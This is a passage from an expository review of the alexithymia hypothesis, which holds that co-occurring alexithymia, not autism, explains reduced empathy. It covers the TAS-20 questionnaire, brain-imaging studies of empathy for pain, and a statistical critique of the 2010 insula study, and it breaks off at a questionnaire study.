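# Alexithymia and Empathy: Recognising an Emotion Without Sharing It

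## Alexithymia, the parts of empathy and the alexithymia hypothesis

Alexithymia is a trait marked by difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings and by a focus on external events rather than inner experience. It is not a diagnosis. Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition, which clinicians diagnose from difficulties in social communication and from restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. Alexithymia is far more common in autistic people than in others, and since about 2010 a group of psychologists has argued that alexithymia, rather than autism itself, accounts for the reduced empathy that many studies have reported in autistic people. The argument depends on distinguishing between recognising what another person feels and coming to feel it as well, both of which are commonly called empathy. The distinction also matters in research on brain injury and psychopathy,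 and more recently for AI systems that can name a user's emotion and may feel nothing themselves.

### The trait and its questionnaire

The psychiatrists John Nemiah and Peter Sifneos described alexithymia in the 1970s, based on work with psychosomatic patients. The name joins the Greek for "not", "word" and "feeling". People with the trait have emotions and often know that they are having one. But they may not know whether it is sadness, anger or fear, as Bird and Cook (2013) explain in *Mixed emotions*. Some also have trouble telling a feeling from the physical sensations that come with it, so they might mistake a pounding heart before an exam for illness.

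Most researchers now work with three facets of alexithymia: difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them to others, and externally oriented thinking, which is the habit of attending to the concrete details of events rather than to one's own reactions. Early accounts included a fourth, a sparse fantasy life. It dropped out because the developers of the standard questionnaire removed the first version's statements about daydreaming. The review *Alexithymia and eating disorders* reports that they did so because answers to these statements correlated poorly with the rest of the scale.

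That questionnaire is the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, or TAS-20. Respondents rate 20 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 20 and 100. *Behavioral Restriction Determines Left Attentional Bias* lists seven statements on identifying feelings, five on describing them and eight on externally oriented thinking. A typical statement is "I have feelings that I can't quite identify". A total of 61 or more conventionally counts as alexithymia, 51 to 60 as borderline, and 50 or less as its absence. *Aggression, Alexithymia and Sense of Coherence in a Sample of Schizophrenic Outpatients* uses these bands, while other studies shift the lower boundary by about a point. The cut-offs are a convenience, since people who score 60 and 61 differ little, yet a prevalence figure counts only the second as alexithymic.

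Bird and Cook expect the scale to understate alexithymia in the people who have it most severely, because answering accurately takes some emotional awareness. They also cite early evidence that supports the scale. Among autistic people, scores were related to how closely reported arousal matched arousal measured by skin conductance and heart rate. The scale therefore seems to detect a real gap between bodily and reported arousal, though imprecisely.

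### Noticing, interpreting, feeling, responding

Researchers have never settled on one definition of empathy. *Autism and empathy*, an editorial by Fletcher-Watson and Bird in the journal *Autism*, offers the most useful division for the autism debate, breaking an empathic episode into four steps. Suppose a colleague comes back from a phone call with wet eyes. An observer must first notice this, which takes attention at the right moment. The observer must then interpret it correctly, since the tears could be from grief or relief. Third, the observer feels some of the colleague's grief. Last, the observer decides on a response and expresses it, by saying something, making tea or tactfully leaving the room.

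A person who fails at any of the four steps looks much like someone who doesn't care. Fletcher-Watson and Bird argue in their editorial that autistic people may differ at every step except feeling. An autistic person absorbed in one thing may not notice that someone's eyes are wet. Interpretation may be harder, especially for someone who has trouble identifying their own feelings or who is reading a person from another group (non-autistic people also often misread autistic expressions). The non-autistic majority sets the conventions for responding, and a person who departs from them can seem cold. Feeling is the only step that belongs to empathy alone, and it is also the hardest to measure. Whether it is unaffected in autism is an empirical question, and Fletcher-Watson and Bird's confidence that it is rests largely on research in which Bird took part.

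The other terms in the field fit this sequence fairly well. Emotion recognition, judging correctly what another person feels, is the interpreting step and requires noticing first. Affect sharing is the feeling step, in which someone comes to feel what another person feels because that person feels it.

Tania Singer, a neuroscientist whose group ran early brain-imaging studies of empathy, uses a stricter definition with four conditions: a person has an emotional state, it resembles the other's state, observing or imagining the other's state caused it, and the person knows that the other is its source (Singer, 2025, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*). The last condition, self-other distinction, separates empathy from emotional contagion, as when one crying baby sets off another. Bird and Cook deliberately leave it out. On their working definition,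 empathy occurs whenever perceiving another's emotional state causes a person to experience that state. Their argument is therefore about whether a person comes to share the feeling, and doesn't address whether the person keeps track of whose it is.

Another person's suffering can also lead to personal distress or empathic concern. Personal distress is self-focused discomfort. In Singer's account it sets in when the shared feeling grows so strong that self-other distinction blurs, and it often makes people want to get away. Empathic concern, which she also calls compassion, is care for the other's welfare. It need not match what the other feels, since one can worry about a terrified friend without being terrified. The four steps do not list concern separately, but it fits most naturally between feeling and responding, as a motive for the response. It may not even need the feeling step, since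 a person could work out that a friend is frightened, feel no fear, and still want to help. Questionnaires often combine affect sharing, concern and distress into one broad construct, affective empathy, so a low score does not show which of them is low.

Theory of mind is a separate ability to work out another person's beliefs and intentions, and it doesn't involve sharing a feeling. An example is realising that a colleague still thinks the meeting is at three because nobody told her it had moved. Singer reports that such tasks engage a network that includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, while empathy for pain engages the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex. Singer also reports that people who are good at one of these abilities are not reliably good at the other.

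Researchers do not use the terms for the parts of empathy consistently. "Cognitive empathy" usually means understanding what others think and feel, which includes both emotion recognition and perspective-taking, but Bird and Cook use it as another name for theory of mind. Researchers have also used the same test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, to measure both theory of mind and empathy. In this test, people see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose the mental state it expresses. The test contains many emotion words, so alexithymia could lower the score, and it does not measure whether the person taking it feels anything.

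### The shared-network model

The shared-network model is the usual explanation for why trouble with one's own feelings might affect empathy for other people. Bird, Silani and colleagues set it out in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (2010) before testing it in a brain scanner. The model starts from interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The insular cortex maps that state and, with it, how a person feels. Imaging studies found that experiencing disgust, pain, touch or taste activates brain regions that overlap with those activated by seeing someone else experience it. Researchers have studied pain the most, and they find the overlap for pain most consistently in the anterior insula.

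Singer adds that the overlap in pain is limited to its emotional side. The regions that register where on the body it hurts did not become active when the pain was someone else's. Singer also notes that there is no single empathy area, because the regions involved depend on which emotion is being shared.

The model's proponents infer from the overlap that the brain uses the same systems to represent a person's own feelings and other people's. If those systems represent the person's own sadness poorly, they should represent a friend's sadness poorly too. People with alexithymia should therefore share less of what others feel.

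The shared-network inference is plausible but has a weakness. The TAS-20 measures difficulty in identifying and describing feelings, which could arise in more than one way. Bird and Cook mention a proposal, still contested, that there are two types of alexithymia, one in which bodily arousal is low and one in which arousal is normal but disconnected from higher cognition. The inference is straightforward for the first type. In the second, an observer's body might respond normally to another person's pain, but the observer would be unable to say what had happened. Affect sharing would then be at least partly intact, and only the report of it would be missing. Bird, Silani and colleagues saw this problem in an earlier study that had relied on self-reported empathy, which was one reason they measured brain responses directly.

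Bird and Cook also hold that people use their own emotional processes to recognise emotions as well as to share them, so alexithymia should impair both. Taken strictly, this leaves little room for someone who recognises an emotion accurately without sharing any of it. Such a person would have to recognise it in another way, perhaps from learned cues or by reasoning from the situation. The model's proponents accept that theory of mind provides at least one other way to understand minds, but the model does not settle how far theory of mind can support emotion recognition.

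### From an empathy deficit to the alexithymia hypothesis

The view that autistic people lack empathy is nearly as old as the diagnosis. Leo Kanner and Hans Asperger both described emotional difficulties in their first cases in the 1940s. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen later developed the best-known theory based on this view. He characterised autistic people as low on "empathizing" and high on "systemizing", the drive to analyse or construct systems. Empathizing, as he defines it, includes both taking another person's perspective and sharing their feelings. A person could therefore be low on empathizing because of weak theory of mind alone, even if they share other people's feelings normally.

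The evidence for a general emotional deficit in autism was also patchier than the standard account suggested. Bird and Cook reviewed it in 2013 and found that studies of facial emotion recognition were split almost evenly on whether there was a deficit. A meta-analysis had found a small average effect. Several questionnaire studies showed lower empathy scores in autistic groups, while several others showed no difference, and some autistic people and their families reported unusually strong empathy. The literature did consistently show wide variation among autistic people.

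Bird and Cook proposed the alexithymia hypothesis, which holds that when autistic people have emotional difficulties, including reduced empathy, these come from co-occurring alexithymia rather than autism. Alexithymia and autism are separate constructs. Many autistic people do not have alexithymia, and many people with severe alexithymia show no signs of autism. Under the hypothesis, an autistic person without alexithymia should empathise as well as anyone else, and a non-autistic person with severe alexithymia should have the same difficulty as an autistic person with severe alexithymia. Difficulties with theory of mind are still attributed to autism. Bird and Cook concluded that researchers should match autistic and comparison groups on alexithymia as routinely as on age, gender and IQ. They also concluded that, if the hypothesis holds, clinicians should no longer treat lack of empathy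 as a marker of autism.

A difference in empathy between autistic and non-autistic people with equal levels of alexithymia would count heavily against the alexithymia hypothesis. The 2010 scanner study found no such difference. Results in younger people are less consistent. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* (2021) found that alexithymia predicted empathy in preadolescents more strongly than autistic traits did. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* (2024) found that alexithymia did not account for the link between autistic traits and poorer emotion recognition in adolescents. The adolescent study used parents' reports. Because it tested recognising emotions rather than sharing them, it is stronger evidence against the wider hypothesis than against the part about empathy.

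### How common alexithymia is, and why that matters

The hypothesis can explain something only if alexithymia is much more common in autistic people than in others, and it is. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, pooled 15 studies that gave a version of the Toronto scale to 366 autistic and 348 non-autistic people. The autistic groups scored about one and a half standard deviations higher, a very large difference for psychology. The gap was large for identifying feelings (1.28) and describing them (1.29), and smaller for externally oriented thinking (0.50).

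Nine of the studies also counted the people above the cut-off. On average, 49.93% of autistic participants were above it, against 4.89% of comparison participants. The share ranged across studies from 33.3% to 63% in the autistic groups and from 0% to 20% in the comparison groups. The pooled risk ratio, which compares the two groups within each study, was 6.50 (95% confidence interval 3.26 to 12.93), lower than the tenfold difference between the two averages.

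The 50% figure for autistic people is more reliable than the 5% figure for comparison participants. In the counts Kinnaird and colleagues list, only 11 of 207 comparison participants scored above the cut-off, and 9 of those 11 came from two studies. The average also seems to contain an error. One person out of 15 is listed as 0.1% instead of 6.7%, and correcting this gives an average of about 5.3%. Other estimates for the general population are higher: Bird and Cook give 10%, and *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* (2023) gives 12%, along with 55.7% to 66.2% for autistic adults at specialist clinics. The groups still differ widely, but "about 5%" is probably low for the general population.

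Two limits of the pooled studies matter more. Depression and anxiety are common in autistic people and are associated with alexithymia, but only one study adjusted for them. In that study, the difference shrank but remained significant. Many of the studies also recruited only autistic people without intellectual disability or language difficulties, so the 50% figure may not hold for the rest of the autistic population.

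An invented example shows how such a difference in prevalence can make autistic and non-autistic people differ in average empathic response. Suppose that people without alexithymia average 1.0 on some measure of empathic response and people with it average 0.4, whether or not they are autistic. If 50 of 100 autistic people have alexithymia, the group average is (50 × 0.4 + 50 × 1.0)/100 = 0.70. If 5 of 100 non-autistic people have it, the group average is (5 × 0.4 + 95 × 1.0)/100 = 0.97.

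A researcher who recorded only diagnosis and empathy would find a gap of 0.27 and might reasonably conclude that autism reduces empathy. In this example it has no effect of its own. Half of the autistic group respond exactly as most non-autistic people do. In general the group average is 1 − 0.6p, where p is the share of the group with alexithymia, so the result depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample:

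| Group | Share with alexithymia | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, lowest share in the pooled studies | 33.3% | 0.80 |
| Autistic, average share | 50% | 0.70 |
| Autistic, highest share in the pooled studies | 63% | 0.62 |
| Non-autistic, about the pooled average | 5% | 0.97 |
| Non-autistic, higher general-population estimate | 12% | 0.93 |

Many studies in this field have about 20 people in each group. Chance alone could easily put 6 people with alexithymia into one autistic sample and 14 into another, giving averages of 0.82 and 0.58. According to Bird and Cook, the older literature looked so inconsistent because some samples contained many people with alexithymia and others few, and hardly anyone had checked.

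The group averages cannot prove the hypothesis, though, because the autistic average would also be 0.70 if autism lowered every autistic person's response to that level and alexithymia had no effect. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare autistic and non-autistic people with equal levels of alexithymia. They therefore need to measure the trait and recruit non-autistic people with high scores, who are scarce.

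Even such a clean result would not explain why the two conditions occur together so often. Bird and Cook speculate, admittedly with little evidence, that a shared vulnerability to weak neural connectivity produces autism, alexithymia or both, depending on which networks it affects. In that case alexithymia is a confounder, and autism does not cause the empathy gap. But if being autistic makes a person more likely to develop alexithymia, then autism does lower the average response through alexithymia, and the 0.27 in the example is that indirect effect. It would still be wrong to expect reduced empathy from any particular autistic person without knowing whether that person has alexithymia.

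## Brain imaging of responses to another person's pain

Brain imaging might show whether people with alexithymia share less of what others feel or merely fail to notice that they share it. Questionnaires can't show this because they rely on people to describe their responses to someone else's suffering, which a person in a scanner doesn't have to do. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow local brain activity with a delay of a few seconds. Most of this research uses pain, largely because an experimenter can deliver it safely, at a set strength and a known moment, to either of two people.

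### The empathy-for-pain experiment

Tania Singer's group introduced the standard design in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). Sixteen couples took part, according to HealthDay. In each couple, the woman lay in the scanner while her partner sat next to it, and both wore electrodes on the right hand that gave short shocks, some painful and some not. She knew from a signal when her partner was getting a painful shock.

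The researchers subtract the activity during mild shocks from the activity during painful ones, which leaves the part of the response due to pain. They do this once for the woman's own shocks and once for her partner's, then look for areas that appear on both maps. In 2004 these were the anterior insula on both sides, the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum. The posterior insula, the sensorimotor cortex and a part of the cingulate further back responded only to the woman's own pain. Women with higher empathy scores also had stronger activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate, which is some reason to think that the overlap is related to empathy and not just to being startled.

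The design suits autism research because participants don't need to see faces. Autistic people may look less at other people's eyes or have trouble reading expressions, and either could weaken their response to a picture of someone in pain. When a signal indicates the pain, participants don't have to notice or interpret an expression, so a weak response is more likely to reflect the feeling step. However, most real encounters with suffering come without such a signal, so the experiment does not closely resemble them.

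### From one's own emotions to a partner's pain

In the first brain-imaging experiment relevant to the alexithymia hypothesis, Silani and colleagues (2008, summarised by Bird and colleagues) asked autistic and non-autistic people to introspect on their own emotions. Anterior insula activity was related to self-reported alexithymia in the same way in both groups, and autistic participants without alexithymia had normal activity there. Insula activity also correlated with scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used empathy questionnaire. But participants did not watch another person suffer, so the experiment could not show whether the response to another's pain was weaker too.

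For the 2010 experiment, the researchers screened a larger pool with the TAS-20 and selected 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men, so that both groups ranged from low to high alexithymia. The groups were close in age (about 35 on average) and IQ (116 and 119). Each man was asked to bring someone he was close to. For the three autistic men and one non-autistic man who couldn't, a researcher they had got to know during earlier sessions took the partner's place. Ten non-autistic men brought a romantic partner, compared with only five autistic men, while nine autistic men brought a relative. Earlier experiments suggested that people respond more strongly to a romantic partner than to someone they don't know well, so this imbalance, if it had any effect, should have weakened the autistic group's responses. The groups did not differ on a questionnaire about how close the relationships were.

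Before the scan, the researchers set the shocks to each person's pain threshold. The participant then lay in the scanner with his left hand on a tilted board next to his partner's right hand. He could see both hands in a mirror, but nothing else of his partner. On each trial, an arrow's colour showed who would get the shock, and its shade showed whether the shock would be painful (dark) or mild (light). After 3.5 seconds, a small circle marked the start of the one-second shock. The participant then moved a cursor to rate how unpleasant the trial had been, from −10 (very unpleasant) to +10 (very pleasant), on a scale his partner couldn't see. Only the partner got shocks for the first nine minutes, and only the participant did for the next nine.

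The main measure was activity in a single region of the left anterior insula while the partner got painful shocks, minus activity there while the partner got mild ones. Bird and colleagues took this region from two earlier experiments on men, in which it had responded both to the men's own pain and to someone else's. Choosing the region in advance is a strength of the study, because researchers who search the whole brain for the spot that correlates best with a questionnaire will nearly always find one, and the correlation there will look larger than it is.

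The more alexithymia a man reported, the less this region responded to his partner's pain. The correlation was −0.506 in the autistic group and −0.536 in the non-autistic group. The two regression lines didn't differ significantly in slope or height, and after Bird and colleagues adjusted for alexithymia, the groups didn't differ in activity either. When they searched the rest of the brain, they found that the non-autistic men responded more strongly only in visual cortex, which plays no known part in empathy for pain.

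The TAS-20 might partly measure how autistic someone is. If so, adjusting for it would also remove whatever autism contributes, and the groups would come out equal even if autism itself affected the response. To check this, the researchers used the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which an examiner scores a person's behaviour during a set of social tasks. ADOS scores were unrelated to both alexithymia and the insula response. The check is useful but not conclusive, since it relies on 18 men. Five of them fell below at least one of the ADOS cut-offs despite their clinical diagnoses, and none had an IQ under 91, so the result applies to a fairly mildly affected part of the autistic population.

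### Ratings that didn't follow the brain

The unpleasantness ratings are the study's hardest result to reconcile with the alexithymia hypothesis. If men with alexithymia share less of a partner's pain, they should find it less unpleasant to witness, but their ratings didn't show this. The correlation between alexithymia and ratings of the partner's shocks was close to zero in both the autistic group (−0.055) and the other group (0.153). The men's ratings of their own shocks were just as unrelated to alexithymia.

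Bird and colleagues speculate that men with alexithymia answered by following a rule. They could reason that a dark arrow means a friend is in pain and that a friend's pain is unpleasant, then move the cursor to the left without needing to feel anything. Silani and colleagues had found the same mismatch in 2008, when insula activity varied with alexithymia but ratings did not.

Some evidence from another task fits this. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities*, a review of work on the insula, describes an experiment in which people judged others' pain from their facial expressions, and those with high alexithymia gave lower estimates. Participants had no arrow to go by, so a simple rule would have been harder to use. But the task required them to read faces, and those with high alexithymia may have misread the pain without sharing any less of it.

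A simpler possibility is that the ratings were accurate, men with alexithymia found their partner's pain as unpleasant as everyone else did, and the insula signal measures something else. The experiment does not rule this out. Its only evidence that alexithymia reduces affect sharing is a brain signal, which the one behavioural measure did not support.

The groups also differed in how far apart they rated painful and mild shocks to the partner. Non-autistic men rated the painful shocks at −5.5 on average and the mild ones at +2.1, a gap of 7.6 points. Autistic men gave −4.6 and −1.2, a gap of 3.4. Most of the difference is in the mild shocks, which the non-autistic men seem to have found slightly pleasant, perhaps out of relief when the light arrow came up. The insula measure is also painful minus mild, but it didn't differ between the groups, so the ratings and the insula response don't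 seem to reflect the same thing.

### What thirty-six men can show

With 18 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.47 to be statistically significant. A study of this size therefore detects a relation only when it appears strong, and on average it overestimates the relations it detects. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. This gives an interval from about −0.79 to −0.05 for the autistic group and from about −0.80 to −0.09 for the non-autistic group, so each correlation alone is compatible with anything from a very strong relation to a negligible one.

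Two separate groups gave nearly the same result, which strengthens the evidence considerably. Combining them gives a correlation of about −0.52, with an interval from −0.73 to −0.22. So there was probably a real link between alexithymia and this signal in men like these, though it could be rather weak.

The claims that autism made no difference have much weaker support. One is that alexithymia and insula activity were related in the same way in both groups. With 18 people in each group, two correlations have to differ by about 1.0 on the z scale for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The correlation in the non-autistic men was −0.536, so the study could reliably have detected a difference only if the correlation in the autistic men had been about +0.40, meaning that greater alexithymia went with a considerably stronger response.

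The comparison of average activity has the same problem. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or around 0.8 once the adjustment for alexithymia has removed some of the variation. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Bird and colleagues report an F value below 1 for this comparison, so the difference they observed was less than about a third of a standard deviation. But the 95% interval around any such difference extends to at least two thirds of a standard deviation on one side. Autism could therefore have a moderate effect of its own on this signal, in either direction, that the experiment would probably have missed.

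The matching wasn't perfect either. The autistic men averaged 57.2 on the TAS-20 and the others 50.3. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.13), but it is half a standard deviation, and the statistical adjustment had to account for it.

The region was also very small, at 108 cubic millimetres, or four voxels, the little cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. (Smoothing blurs each voxel with its neighbours, so the signal came from a somewhat larger area.) *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a meta-analysis with 1,112 participants in its comparison of observed pain with no pain, found a cluster about 90 times as large, at 9,800 cubic millimetres, over the left anterior insula and the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus. The cluster's peak is about 13 mm from the centre of the region in the 2010 study, mostly further back. The region is in roughly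 the right place, but it covers only a small part of the tissue that responds to other people's pain, and alexithymia or autism could have different effects in the rest. Bird and colleagues also compared men with low and high alexithymia across the whole brain and found a peak very near the same spot, though only at a lenient threshold without correction for the number of places searched.

Autistic and non-autistic men usually differ widely in alexithymia. The researchers deliberately removed most of that difference by matching the groups, which made both samples unusual. They acknowledge this and predict that in representative samples the autistic group would show weaker insula activity, because more of its members have alexithymia.

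This prediction is hard to test, as a rough calculation shows. Autistic groups score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on the Toronto scale. If the true correlation is −0.52, and scores vary about as much as they did in the 2010 study, the autistic group's average response should be about 0.52 × 1.5 = 0.78 standard deviations lower. A study with 20 people in each group would detect that difference about two times in three. If the true correlation is −0.3, the difference would be 0.45 standard deviations, and the same study would detect it less than one time in three. So even if the hypothesis is right, small studies of representative samples should often give conflicting results about whether autistic people respond less.

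### Later scans of autistic people

They do disagree. *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review, calls the results on empathy for pain in autism contradictory. The fullest comparison is in Lassalle, Zürcher and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of anxiety and alexithymia on brain activations*, who set their own experiment beside the 2010 study and four others, by Hadjikhani, Fan, Gu and Krach and their colleagues:

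| Study | What participants saw | Response in the autistic group | Relation to alexithymia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues, 2010 | Arrow announcing a shock to a familiar person | No difference | Weaker insula response with more alexithymia, in both groups |
| Hadjikhani and colleagues, 2014 | Strangers' faces showing pain | No difference | Not reported |
| Fan and colleagues, 2014 | Strangers' injured body parts | Weaker in anterior insula and cingulate | None found in the insula of autistic participants |
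| Gu and colleagues, 2015 | Strangers' hands and feet in painful situations | Stronger in anterior insula | Not reported |
| Krach and colleagues, 2015 | Strangers' hands and feet in painful situations | No difference in anterior insula or cingulate | Not reported |
| Lassalle and colleagues, 2018 | Clips of strangers' hands and feet being hurt | Weaker in left inferior frontal gyrus, no difference in anterior insula | Weaker insula response with more alexithymia, across both groups |

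Four of these experiments showed strangers' limbs. One found a weaker insula response in autistic people, one found a stronger response, and two found no difference. The kind of picture therefore can't explain the different results. Lassalle and colleagues point out that differences in how many participants had alexithymia might explain them, but this is hard to check because most of the studies didn't report it. Chance could explain the results equally well. *Empathy in Females With Autism Spectrum Disorder* also found a weaker response in the anterior insula, this time in autistic females, whom the 2010 study didn't include. It didn't measure alexithymia either, and lists this among its limitations.

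A limited search found no direct replication of the 2010 experiment, meaning a second study with a familiar partner, arrows in place of pictures, and autistic and non-autistic groups matched on alexithymia. The closest is a 2018 experiment by Lassalle and colleagues. Participants watched one-second clips in which a knife or syringe wounded a stranger's hand or foot, a spider, worm or other creature fell on it, or a pen or ball touched it, and classified each clip as painful, disgusting or neutral. After the researchers excluded people who moved too much in the scanner, 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic participants remained, aged 15 to 43. The non-autistic group had ordinary levels of alexithymia, so the experiment tests the prediction about representative samples.

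The groups didn't differ in the anterior insula, so the prediction about that region failed, though groups this small provide little evidence either way. Of the ten regions that Lassalle and colleagues tested, only the left inferior frontal gyrus responded less in autistic participants, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for alexithymia. Autistic participants also classified the clips less accurately (78% against 88%), and that difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

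Both differences disappeared just as well when the researchers adjusted for anxiety instead. The autistic group was more anxious, and more anxious people tended to have more alexithymia. Together the two traits accounted for 20% of the variation in the anterior insula's response to pain. Of those 20 percentage points, 12 could be attributed to either trait, 5 to alexithymia alone and 3 to anxiety alone. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the one region with a group difference, anxiety alone accounted for 12% of the variation and alexithymia alone for about 0.1%. Bird and colleagues don't report measuring anxiety, so some of what they attributed to alexithymia may have been due to anxiety.

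The 2018 results are moderately encouraging for the link between alexithymia and the insula itself. Across all participants the correlation was −0.37. This is weaker than in 2010, as expected when a first estimate comes from a small sample, but it has the same sign and comes from a different task in a different laboratory. However, Lassalle and colleagues correlated several questionnaires with ten regions, and with that many tests a p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence. Their whole-brain search found no correlation with alexithymia.

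One result counts against the hypothesis. Among the autistic participants, those with higher ADOS scores had weaker anterior insula activity when they saw another person's pain, with a correlation of −0.47. Bird and colleagues had found no such relation. If the result holds up, autism is linked to a weaker response, at least within an autistic group. The link might still be indirect, because people with higher ADOS scores might also have more alexithymia or anxiety, and 19 people are too few to tell.

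In a separate experiment, published in the *European Journal of Neuroscience*, Lassalle, Zürcher and colleagues (2018) concluded that whether autistic people respond less depends on the type of stimulus. The differences were in the inferior frontal gyrus and the secondary somatosensory cortex, which they connect with embodiment, a kind of bodily imitation of what one sees. This is one way to reconcile the scan results. A clip of a needle entering a stranger's foot calls for simulating what it does to the body, whereas an arrow only indicates that someone familiar is in pain. Autistic people might simulate less and still care just as much about the friend. The idea is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

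The more recent paper *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* still cites the 2010 experiment and the 2018 one on anxiety and alexithymia as its imaging support for the alexithymia hypothesis. In 2010, Bird and colleagues had called for a more ambitious study that would give both an empathy task and a theory-of-mind task to four groups: autistic and non-autistic people with low and high alexithymia. If the hypothesis is right, autism should lower performance only on the theory-of-mind task, and alexithymia only on the empathy task. Their 2010 study couldn't test this because it had no theory-of-mind task, although the autistic men reported less perspective-taking on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

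### Scans of alexithymia without autism

The hypothesis also predicts that non-autistic people with alexithymia will respond less to other people's pain. This prediction is easier to test because it doesn't require an autistic group, but the results are mixed.

Moriguchi and colleagues (2007) showed pictures of hands and feet in painful situations to people with alexithymia and to healthy controls. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the group with alexithymia had weaker activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the pons, the cerebellum and the rear part of the left anterior cingulate. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch*, another review, adds that this group scored low on empathy questionnaires. Reviewers usually cite the study as support, but the support is only general. In the 2004 experiment, the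 rear part of the anterior cingulate responded only to a person's own pain, while the part that responds to both one's own and another person's pain is further forward.

*The alexithymic brain* counts Moriguchi's work among several studies that found the opposite in the insula, where people with alexithymia had greater activity in response to both real pain and pictures of painful things. The review explains the difference from the 2010 result by location and by how direct the pain was. The greater activity was in the posterior insula, which processes raw bodily sensation. The weaker activity was in the anterior insula, when the participant saw only an arrow and had to imagine what his partner felt. On this account, people with alexithymia may feel pain more strongly at a basic, perceptual level but have trouble experiencing it at a more abstract one.

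That would change our understanding of how alexithymia affects empathy. Someone whose body reacts strongly to another person's injured hand, but who can't turn the reaction into a recognisable feeling on that person's behalf, is still affected by the suffering and might be quite upset by it. However, the review that proposes this account bases it on a few small studies that used different tasks, and did not test it.

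Alkan Härtwig, Aust and colleagues (2020), in *No Words for Feelings?*, found something closer to a simple reduction in sharing. They compared 24 mentally healthy people who had high alexithymia with 26 controls on the Multifaceted Empathy Task, which measures recognising what someone feels separately from responding emotionally. The group with high alexithymia recognised feelings as well as the controls did but had weaker emotional responses. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates emotional arousal, was also lower.

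The skin measure is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to describe a feeling. If people with alexithymia had normal emotional reactions and merely failed to report them, their skin should have responded normally. This is probably the best evidence from the imaging studies that alexithymia can reduce the response itself. But it doesn't fit well with the stronger bodily response that *The alexithymic brain* proposes, and the brain results are also hard to reconcile. The group with high alexithymia had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, where Lassalle and colleagues found less with higher alexithymia. More activity could mean that they were working harder at the task or suppressing their emotions, and less could mean that they weren't simulating the other person's experience. Since either result can be interpreted as reduced empathy, activity in that region isn't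 very informative about it.

### Does insula activity mean shared feeling?

All of this assumes that anterior insula activity indicates that a person shares someone else's pain. The main reason to think so is that the region also responds to one's own pain. But each voxel in the 2010 scans contained hundreds of thousands of neurons. Some could respond to felt pain and others to observed pain, and the scanner would show the same voxel active both times.

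The insula responds to many things besides pain. Singer, Critchley and Preuschoff argued in a 2009 review that it has a common role in feelings, empathy and uncertainty. In the arrow task, a participant waits 3.5 seconds for the person next to him to receive a shock, so part of the measured response could reflect anticipation or alertness to an important signal. If men with alexithymia were only less alert to emotional signals, the insula result would look the same.

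Zaki et al. (2007) accepted that the overlap had been influential, but argued that the brain may still process one's own pain and another person's differently. The 2004 experiment had already found a sensory difference, and they suggested that one's own pain may also prompt ways of coping that are not needed when someone else is in pain. A region that is active in both cases may therefore function differently in each, depending on which other regions it is connected with at the time.

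Researchers have used two methods to test whether felt and observed pain share more than overlapping brain activity. The first examines the fine pattern of activity across many voxels instead of the average. Researchers train a computer program to recognise the pattern that goes with a person's own pain, then test whether it also picks out the trials in which the person watched someone else in pain. The second method changes how much pain people feel themselves. A placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, reduces pain in people who believe it is a painkiller. If it also dulls their response to another person's pain, the two responses probably depend on some of the same processes. Pattern analyses have tended to separate felt from observed pain, while placebo experiments have tended to link them.

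Both could be right. A placebo might act on something general, such as how much unpleasant events matter to a person at the moment, which affects both kinds of pain even if the detailed patterns differ. The insula signal would then be related to feeling without being a copy of the other person's pain. This would still be compatible with the alexithymia hypothesis. People with alexithymia would have a weaker emotional response of some kind to a friend's pain, though it would be too strong to say that they fail to feel what the friend feels.

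The 2008 experiment raises a harder problem, because it found that anterior insula activity varied with alexithymia while people were introspecting on their own emotions, with nobody else's pain involved. In the 2010 experiment, participants knew on every trial that they would have to rate how unpleasant it was a few seconds later, so they had reason to monitor their feelings throughout. Bird and colleagues analysed the rating period separately, but participants could have started introspecting before it. The weaker signal in men with alexithymia could therefore mean that they felt less of their partner's pain, or that they felt it but paid less attention to their feelings. The experiment was meant to distinguish between these possibilities. A version without ratings, with skin conductance recorded during the scan, would come closer to doing so.

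## What people report in questionnaires and first-person accounts

Bird and colleagues used a scanner because questionnaires depend on people's own descriptions of their feelings. But questionnaires are cheap enough to give to several hundred people, which lets researchers detect relations they would miss by scanning 36 men. The strongest result against the alexithymia hypothesis comes from a questionnaire study.

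### Autistic traits against alexithymia

*Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* (Shah, Livingston and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 306 adults aged 18 to 85, recruited online. Participants filled in three questionnaires. The TAS-20 measures alexithymia, a 28-item version of the Autism-Spectrum Quotient measures autistic traits, and the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy gives separate scores for understanding what others feel and for feeling it too.

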